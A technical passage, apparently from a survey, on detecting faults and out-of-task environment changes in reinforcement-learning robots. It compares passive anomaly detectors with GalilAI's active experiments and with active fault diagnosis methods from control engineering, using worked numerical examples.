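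The figure of 0.958 is limited evidence about motor faults. Only four kinds of fault met the conditions for inclusion in every environment. Three were corruptions of recorded sensor readings, and the fourth was a stuck actuator. Exaggerated movement, the change closest to altered motor strength, was excluded from the figure because its severe levels were numerically unstable in three of the six environments. In a separate test on the lunar lander, ACTI scored 0.805 for exaggerated movement and PEDM scored 0.790. For delayed readings on the lander, ACTI scored about 0.68.

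### What happens when faults are rare

AUROC and the rates in these tables come from equal numbers of faulty and clean steps. In use, almost every step is clean. Suppose that one scored step in 1,000 is faulty, and take ACTI's rates of 95 per cent detection and 12.8 per cent false positives. In a million steps, 1,000 are faulty and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 12.8 per cent of the 999,000 clean steps, which is about 127,900. The share of flagged steps that are really faulty is

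950 / (950 + 127,872) ≈ 0.7%

For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1 per cent. The calculation also somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because the 12.8 per cent is an average over tests that each set the threshold using the faulty steps, and engineers waiting for an unknown fault don't have those steps.

Nobody would inspect a robot after every flagged step, and neighbouring steps are not independent, because a broken motor stays broken. If a faulty run has 334 faulty steps out of 500, as on the lunar lander, then one faulty step in 1,000 means one faulty run in 668. An engineer wants to know how many of the other 667 runs would cause a false alarm, and the false positive rate per step does not determine this. If the false positives were clustered, the detector might flag about 85 clean runs from start to finish and no others,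 whereas if they were spread evenly, every run would contain some.

Correlation also limits how much engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. ACTI averages the last 20 steps, so two neighbouring scores share 19 of their 20 terms, and one odd moment can keep the score high for some time. If false positives were independent, the chance that any ten given clean steps were all flagged would be 0.128¹⁰, or about one in a billion. The real chance lies between that and the single-step rate of 12.8 per cent, and engineers can find it only by counting alarms on long clean runs.

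Setting the threshold per episode, as DEXTER+C does, deals with this directly. If 1 per cent of clean runs cause an alarm and the detector catches every faulty run, there are about 6.7 false alarms for each true one, so 13 per cent of alarms are right, compared with 0.7 per cent before. However, the more cautious threshold slows detection, and DEXTER+C's average delay in the six-environment study was 132 steps.

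### New values of varied factors

All these tests compare one normal environment with an altered version of it. None includes a change that the agent was trained to handle, which the detector should ignore. For example, a detector should not raise an alarm when a robot trained on cubes of 1, 2 and 4 kg is given a 3 kg cube, but the tests don't check for this kind of false alarm.

Most of these tests would count an alarm as correct when a factor such as mass changes. Prashant and colleagues train on a pendulum with a mass of 1 and count any mass from 0.1 to 10 as out-of-distribution. Danesh and Fern put changes in mass and in motor power into the same class, and Nasvytis and colleagues include changes in the mass of the agent's body. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues describe exaggerated movement as a stand-in for a change in mass, friction or actuator strength, so a new load and a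 faulty motor are the same test. Treating all these changes alike is reasonable for an agent that trained in a single environment, where every such change is out-of-task, but not for one that trained on many.

In the arm example, a model fitted only to the 2 kg block predicts an acceleration of 2 m/s². With a half-strength motor, the 2 kg block accelerates at 1 m/s². With a healthy motor, a 1 kg block accelerates at 3 m/s². The prediction is off by 1 m/s² in both cases, so the detector gives them the same average score, and no threshold can separate the fault from the lighter block.

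Fitting the model to all three training blocks solves this problem, but the half-strength motor then goes undetected. PEDM has no input for the mass, so its samples have to cover accelerations from 1.2 to 3 m/s². The half-strength motor produces 1 m/s², which is outside that range by much less than the sensor noise. A model that first estimates the mass from recent steps would make sharper predictions, but with the weak motor it would estimate a 4 kg block and predict 1.2 m/s². The error would become large only when the arm moved empty.

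A suitable test would fit the detector to the whole family of training environments and then run it on two kinds of new environment, some with new values of the varied factors and some with a changed held-constant factor. AUROC would measure how often a step from the out-of-task group received a higher anomaly score than one from the in-task group. Sontakke and colleagues worked on this problem and built a neural-network baseline for it. Nobody has published such an AUROC for the detectors described here, and it could be far from their published values. A detector with an AUROC of 0.958 against a single normal environment would get 0.5 on this test if its anomaly scores were as high for an unfamiliar cube as for a broken motor.

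## Detecting a change by experiment

A robot can tell a weak motor from a heavy block by putting the block down and moving its empty arm. Active detection means choosing actions like this to reveal whether something has changed. Sontakke and colleagues built a method, GalilAI, that searches for such actions automatically, without a list of possible faults. Control engineers have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, but their methods usually start with a list of faults and use a much gentler test.

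### How GalilAI works

GalilAI starts with an agent that has a belief encoder and has trained on a family of environments. When the agent enters a new environment, GalilAI collects the training environments whose encoder outputs lie within a chosen distance of the new environment's output. Sontakke and colleagues call this collection the belief set. If the agent tries to lift a cube and fails, for example, the belief set contains the training environments with heavy cubes.

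GalilAI then tries out sequences of actions. It runs each sequence in the new environment and in every environment of the belief set, and divides the resulting observations into two clusters, C₁ and C₂. The sequence's score is

(smallest distance between a result in C₁ and a result in C₂) − (largest distance within C₁) − (largest distance within C₂)

The score is high when both clusters are tight and far apart. GalilAI keeps the sequence with the highest score. If the new environment is then alone in its cluster, GalilAI reports an out-of-task transfer.

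The method relies on the environments in the belief set having similar values of the varied factors, because the encoder represents them similarly, and identical values of the held-constant factors. A new in-task environment should share these similarities, so no action should separate it cleanly from the rest. If a held-constant factor has changed, the new environment differs from all the others in that factor, and an action that exposes the factor should give the cleanest split.

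The score comes from *Causal Curiosity*, where Sontakke and colleagues used it to reward agents that had no other task. They wanted the agents to find experiments whose results depend on one causal factor at a time. They reasoned that results take more information to describe when several independent factors affect them, so if a model with only two clusters describes the results well, few factors are probably involved. The agents learned to grasp and lift blocks, which sorts them by mass, and to push objects gently so that spheres rolled and cubes did not.

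### A weak motor on the arm

Suppose the arm from the earlier example trained with its motor at full strength on blocks that included 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 kg. The motor then drops to half strength, and the arm pushes a 0.5 kg block, which accelerates at 2 m/s², as a 2 kg block did in training. The encoder places this new environment near the training environments with those three blocks, and these three environments form the belief set. Let the distance between two results be the difference in acceleration. GalilAI can either push the block or move the empty arm, with a 6 N command in both experiments.

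Pushing the block accelerates it at 2.07, 2.00 and 1.94 m/s² in the three environments of the belief set, and at 2.00 m/s² in the new environment. The best split of these four results separates the 1.9 kg training block from the other three blocks, and its score is almost zero.

The empty arm gives readings of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 m/s² in the belief set, which differ only by measurement noise, and 3.0 m/s² in the new environment. With the new environment in its own cluster, the gap between clusters is 5.9 − 3.0 = 2.9. The training cluster has a spread of 0.2, so the score is 2.9 − 0.2 = 2.7. GalilAI selects this experiment and reports an out-of-task transfer.

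With a healthy motor, the new reading might be 6.05. A split that isolates this reading would score 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. The best split isolates the training reading of 5.9 and scores 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so GalilAI reports an in-task transfer.

Noise can still cause a false alarm. If the healthy arm had given 6.25, the best split would have isolated it with a score of only −0.05. When four readings differ only by uniformly distributed noise, the best split isolates the new reading one time in six. Sontakke and colleagues observe that the score should be lower for in-task transfers, but their rule sets no minimum score, so a user would have to choose one.

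### Tests in two simulators

Sontakke and colleagues tested GalilAI on the three-fingered robot in CausalWorld. They also tested it in MuJoCo, another physics simulator, on the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker and Half-Cheetah. In each experiment, one factor varied during training and another stayed constant. At test time both took a range of values, and GalilAI ran with ten random seeds at each pair of values. A perfect detector would raise no alarms when the held-constant factor had its training value, and would raise an alarm on all ten seeds when it had any other value. Unlike the tests of passive detectors, this design checks whether a detector ignores changes in a factor that varied in training.

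| Simulator | Varied in training | Changed at test time | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Mass of the block | Perception frequency (how often the sensors report) | Perfect |
| CausalWorld | Mass or size of the block | Damping of the robot's motors | Successful some distance from the training value |
| CausalWorld | Size of the block | Mass of the block | Successful some distance from the training value |
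| MuJoCo | Mass of the body | Wind | Relatively easy, most accurate on Half-Cheetah |
| MuJoCo | Friction with the ground | Mass of the body | Good for large changes, poor at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal mass on Half-Cheetah and Hopper |
| MuJoCo | Mass of the body | Gravity | Hardest, with limited success near the normal 9.8 m/s² |

GalilAI raised no false alarms in the CausalWorld experiments, but ten runs at one pair of values are a small sample. A detector with a true detection rate of 74 per cent would detect the change in all ten runs about one time in twenty.

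Sontakke and colleagues built a baseline from probabilistic neural networks, which predict a distribution over the next state. They fitted one group of networks to a training environment and another to the new environment, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' predictions. A divergence above a threshold counted as an out-of-task transfer. They found that the baseline either missed many changes or raised many false alarms.

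This is a weak baseline. It compares the new environment with one training environment at a time, so an unfamiliar mass can raise the divergence as much as a fault can. The threshold is the mean divergence over the first few random seeds. If those runs include the changed environment, later runs may fall below the threshold about half the time, even when the change is large. GalilAI's advantage over this baseline doesn't show how GalilAI would compare with PEDM or ACTI.

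The tests also give little evidence about broken motors. The only actuator defect tested was damping, a resistance that grows with a joint's speed, and GalilAI missed small changes in it. Sontakke and colleagues did not test a weak motor or a locked joint, although a broken actuator is their main example of an out-of-task change. The abstract of the version published at the 2022 International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics contains the same claims as the 2021 preprint.

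### The experiments that GalilAI found

GalilAI found free fall as an experiment for detecting a change in gravity. In most other movements, a change in gravity can look like a change in mass. If a leg pushes a 1 kg body upwards with 20 N, the body accelerates at 20 − 9.8 = 10.2 m/s². A 1.25 kg body accelerates at only 6.2 m/s², as would the 1 kg body if gravity rose to 13.8 m/s². In free fall there is no push, and the acceleration equals gravity whatever the mass. A small change in gravity is still hard to see in a short experiment. In a tenth of a second, a body falls 4.9 cm under normal gravity and 5.9 cm if gravity is 20 per cent stronger.

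To detect wind, the agents used their bodies as sails, or did front flips and rolls in the wind's direction. To detect a change in their own mass when friction also varied, they did headstands, which involve little sideways movement and therefore little friction. In CausalWorld, one finger pushed the block to another finger, which pushed it on, and this worked only when the block was light.

On their project page, Sontakke and colleagues also describe an experiment for detecting altered sensor and control rates. The same commands push a block at the altered rate but not at the normal one. People can understand and repeat experiments like these, so an engineer can check an alarm.

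### What the search requires

GalilAI has to run each new sequence of actions in the training environments as well as the new one. This is easy if all of them are simulated. If the new environment is a real robot and the training environments are simulated, any error in the simulator can look like a fault in the robot. For example, a healthy real arm might accelerate at 5.5 m/s² because of friction that the simulator leaves out. The arm would then be alone in its cluster, with a score of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

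Engineers could instead record reference results on healthy real robots. The robot could then repeat those experiments but not search for new ones, because it would have no reference results for them. Engineers could also search beforehand in a simulator with deliberately altered factors and store the most useful experiments. But they would have to think of the factors in advance, which gives up part of GalilAI's advantage over a list of faults.

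The starting states must also match. Suppose the robot measures the speed of its empty arm after pushing with 6 N for half a second. From rest, the healthy arm reaches 3 m/s and the half-strength arm 1.5 m/s. But if the half-strength arm starts at 1.5 m/s, it also reaches 3 m/s and appears healthy. The algorithm in *Causal Curiosity* avoids this problem by resetting every environment before each attempt, but an aircraft in flight cannot be reset.

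The search also takes time. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke and colleagues tried 30 sequences of six control steps in each of ten rounds, using the best tenth of each round to guide the next. With these settings, a search would need 300 attempts, or 1,800 control steps, in the new environment alone. At ten control steps per second, the robot would move for three minutes, and the 300 resets would add to that time.

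The robot probably has to interrupt its task to run these experiments. When Sontakke and colleagues rewarded agents for curiosity and for lifting blocks at the same time, the agents initially did worse than with either reward alone. The curiosity reward is highest when an action lifts about half of the blocks, whereas the task requires lifting all of them.

### Unfamiliar loads

An extreme value of a varied factor can also put a new environment in a cluster of its own. This can happen with the arm if training also includes blocks of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 kg, and the belief set contains whichever group of three blocks is closer to the encoder's estimate. The table gives the result of the better of the two experiments, pushing the block or moving the empty arm. The measured acceleration of a healthy empty arm is again 6.05 m/s² in the new environment.

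| New environment | Transfer | Selected experiment | Score | Alone in its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy motor, 2 kg block | In-task | Almost a tie | 0.00 | No |
| Half-strength motor, 0.5 kg block | Out-of-task | Empty arm | 2.70 | Yes |
| Motor at 92 per cent strength, 2 kg block | Out-of-task | Empty arm | 0.18 | Yes |
| Healthy motor, 3 kg block | In-task | Push the block | 0.23 | Yes |
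| Healthy motor, 400 kg block | In-task | Push the block | 1.11 | Yes |

The alarm for the 400 kg block is useful even though the transfer is in-task, but the alarm for the 3 kg block is a mistake. That block's mass is well inside the training range, although no training block has a mass close to it. Setting the minimum score high enough to avoid this alarm would also mean missing the slightly weak motor.

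A larger belief set that contains both groups of blocks removes the false alarm, because the 3 kg block then joins the 4 kg group instead of forming its own. But the environments in the larger set also differ in mass, which can hide a motor fault. With the motor at 92 per cent strength, pushing the block now splits the environments by mass and scores 0.34, compared with 0.18 for the empty arm, so GalilAI selects the push and misses the fault. Similar competition between factors might explain some of the misses near the training values in the simulator tests.

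The selected experiment can help identify what changed, which the alarm alone cannot do. In the table, the weak motors stand out when the arm is empty, while the unfamiliar blocks stand out only when the arm pushes them. An engineer could therefore repeat the detection with the block out of reach. If the arm still stands out, the cause is something other than the block.

### Active fault diagnosis

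In active fault diagnosis, control engineers add a test signal to a machine's commands. Khandelwal, Weiland and Khalate (2017) explain in *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* that the signal should usually affect the machine's useful output as little as possible. Engineers write one mathematical model of the healthy machine and one for each expected fault, then compute a signal for which the models predict different responses.

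The choice of signal can greatly affect how long it takes to detect a change. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) tests one fault under 196 constant inputs. Some inputs revealed the fault after one step, while others took at least 42.

Khandelwal and colleagues simulated a healthy system and three faults: an extra resonance, shifted resonances, and a response of about half the normal strength. They computed one 32-sample signal to maximize the smallest mismatch between any model and the response of a different system. After sending it, they recorded the next 32 samples and chose the model with the smallest mismatch, which was the correct model for all four systems. For the half-strength system, the mismatch was 0.025 with the correct model and 0.169 with the healthy one. They prove that the diagnosis is correct if the real system stays within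 a certain distance of its model, but their simulation had no measurement noise.

When measurements are noisy, choosing each input based on the previous results can reduce the number needed. Noom and colleagues compared five models of an oscillating system, three with a high resonance frequency and two with a low one. They ran 1,000 simulations of each method and stopped each run when one model reached a probability of 98 per cent, or after 400 measurements. The median was 119 measurements with a signal fixed in advance and 78 with their best adaptive methods. The fixed signal stayed at one frequency for a long time before switching to the other, whereas the adaptive signals switched once the measurements favoured one group of models.

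Noom and colleagues also diagnosed a system whose feedback controller hid the fault. Without a test signal, they could not reliably identify the correct model. They then added one by varying the controller's targets, normally 3 and 5, by at most 0.05. In the run they report, the probability of the correct model was close to 1 after 400 steps, and the system still approximately followed its targets.

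### Measuring whether a fault can be found

Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025), in *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, measure how well a series of commands separates the true model from the others on the list. For a machine with a single sensor, their measure is

λ = the smallest average of (ŷ_true − ŷ_m)² / S_m over all wrong models m

Here ŷ_true and ŷ_m are the measurements that the true model and model m predict, and S_m is the variance of model m's prediction error. The average covers the latest N steps. If λ is zero, at least one wrong model makes the same predictions as the true one.

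Suppose the true model is the half-strength motor with a 0.5 kg block, and the only alternative is the healthy motor with a 2 kg block. With a noise variance of 0.25, λ is zero while the arm pushes the block and 3² / 0.25 = 36 when the arm moves without it.

A robot can't calculate λ while the true fault is unknown. Kong and colleagues therefore choose the command that maximises the geometric mean of the distances between all pairs of models. The geometric mean is zero if any pair is indistinguishable, whereas an ordinary average could still be high because two other models are very far apart.

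Kong and colleagues tested this on a simulated Mars satellite with an actuator fault that weakened torque about one of its three axes, running 500 trials for each setting. When the satellite used only its ordinary attitude control, the diagnosis failed in more than 45 per cent of trials, even with long records. Designed commands reduced the failures rapidly, but less so with half the available torque. In one trial that they examined closely, the satellite turned much the same way with and without the designed commands, but only the designed commands led to the correct diagnosis.

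### Faults that nobody listed

If the true fault is not on the list, the diagnosis can settle on the closest wrong model, as a belief encoder does. Kong and colleagues add a statistical test that rejects any model whose prediction errors are too large or too small to be noise. If the test rejects every model, their program resets the models to equal probabilities and keeps measuring. If no model reaches 95 per cent probability by the end, the program reports that none fits.

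The experiment simulated two water tanks with three possible leaks. In 20 per cent of trials, the true fault was not on the list. Without the rejection test and the reset, the failure rate approached 20 per cent as the records grew longer, so the program was misdiagnosing nearly all the unlisted faults. With both of these and designed commands, the failure rate fell to almost zero.

The theory behind this result assumes that data from an unlisted fault contradict every listed model. Whether they do depends on the commands, and Kong and colleagues choose commands that separate the listed models from one another. Suppose the list for the arm contains only a healthy motor with blocks of 1, 2 and 4 kg. The empty arm behaves identically under all three models, so their criterion selects pushing. But when pushing, a half-strength motor with a 0.5 kg block looks the same as a healthy motor with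 a 2 kg block, so the diagnosis would be the healthy motor.

GalilAI can avoid this mistake because its search includes the faulty machine. The search can show that moving the empty arm distinguishes this machine from its neighbours, even if nobody had thought of a weak motor. But it needs many more attempts and does not identify the fault. For common faults such as a weak motor, a designed test is faster and more informative. An open search is more useful when the designed test finds nothing and the machine still behaves oddly.

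### Experimenting on a damaged machine

GalilAI's score contains no penalty for risk. On the empty arm, raising the command from 6 N to 12 N doubles both the healthy and the faulty acceleration, so with the same noise the score rises from 2.7 to 5.7. The search therefore favours forceful experiments unless engineers restrict the available actions. Front flips and free falls that are harmless in a simulator could wreck a real robot.

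Methods for active fault diagnosis usually restrict the commands. A limit that is safe for a healthy machine may be too high for a damaged one, so it makes sense to start gently, but this takes longer. A 1 N push of the empty arm gives 0.5 nats of evidence per reading, compared with 18 for a 6 N push, so the robot needs 36 readings at 1 N to learn as much as it would from one at 6 N.

Gentle tests can also miss a fault. If a motor's only fault is a lower maximum torque, as on the Go1, a test that stays below the new maximum won't detect it, however often the robot repeats the test. Gentle tests also miss a motor that overheats only when it pushes hard, and a push hard enough to reveal that fault might destroy the motor.

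Passive detection can limit how often a robot has to take such risks. In the earlier example of rare faults, about 13 per cent of a detector's alarms were right. Suppose that after each alarm the robot puts down its load and takes ten readings with a 1 N push, and that the only possible fault is a half-strength motor. The readings provide 5 nats of evidence on average, which multiplies the odds in favour of the motor's true state by about 150. The probability of a fault then typically rises from 13 to about 96 per cent if the motor is weak, and falls to about 0.1 per cent if it is healthy. The robot can also run the test before starting work, when it carries no load and nobody is nearby.

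### After an alarm

Sontakke and colleagues suggest that an agent could hand control to a human operator after detecting an out-of-task environment, but they did not test this or any other response. The operator would need enough time to take over and some idea of what was wrong. GalilAI would not identify the fault, but it could report the experiment that set the machine apart. Knowing that the arm moves at half its usual acceleration when empty would help an operator more than an alarm alone.

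Stopping is simpler, and it suits a robot that can put its load down safely. Let p be the probability of a fault, c the cost of stopping and L the cost of continuing with the fault. If continuing costs nothing when there is no fault, stopping is cheaper on average when p is greater than c / L. For example, if stopping costs $100 and continuing with a broken motor would cause $2,000 of damage, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of a fault is above 5 per cent.

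The remaining option is to adapt. A diagnosis from a list helps most here, because engineers can prepare a controller for each listed fault and switch to it when the diagnosis is certain enough. They still have to test those controllers, since a correct diagnosis alone did not help the arm with a locked joint. An unlisted fault may have no suitable controller, and learning one by trial and error would require more experiments on the damaged machine.

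The response should also depend on which factor changed. A robot that encounters a 400 kg cube can leave it on the floor and move on to lighter ones. If its motor is weak, switching to another cube does not solve the problem, because that cube will be harder to lift too.
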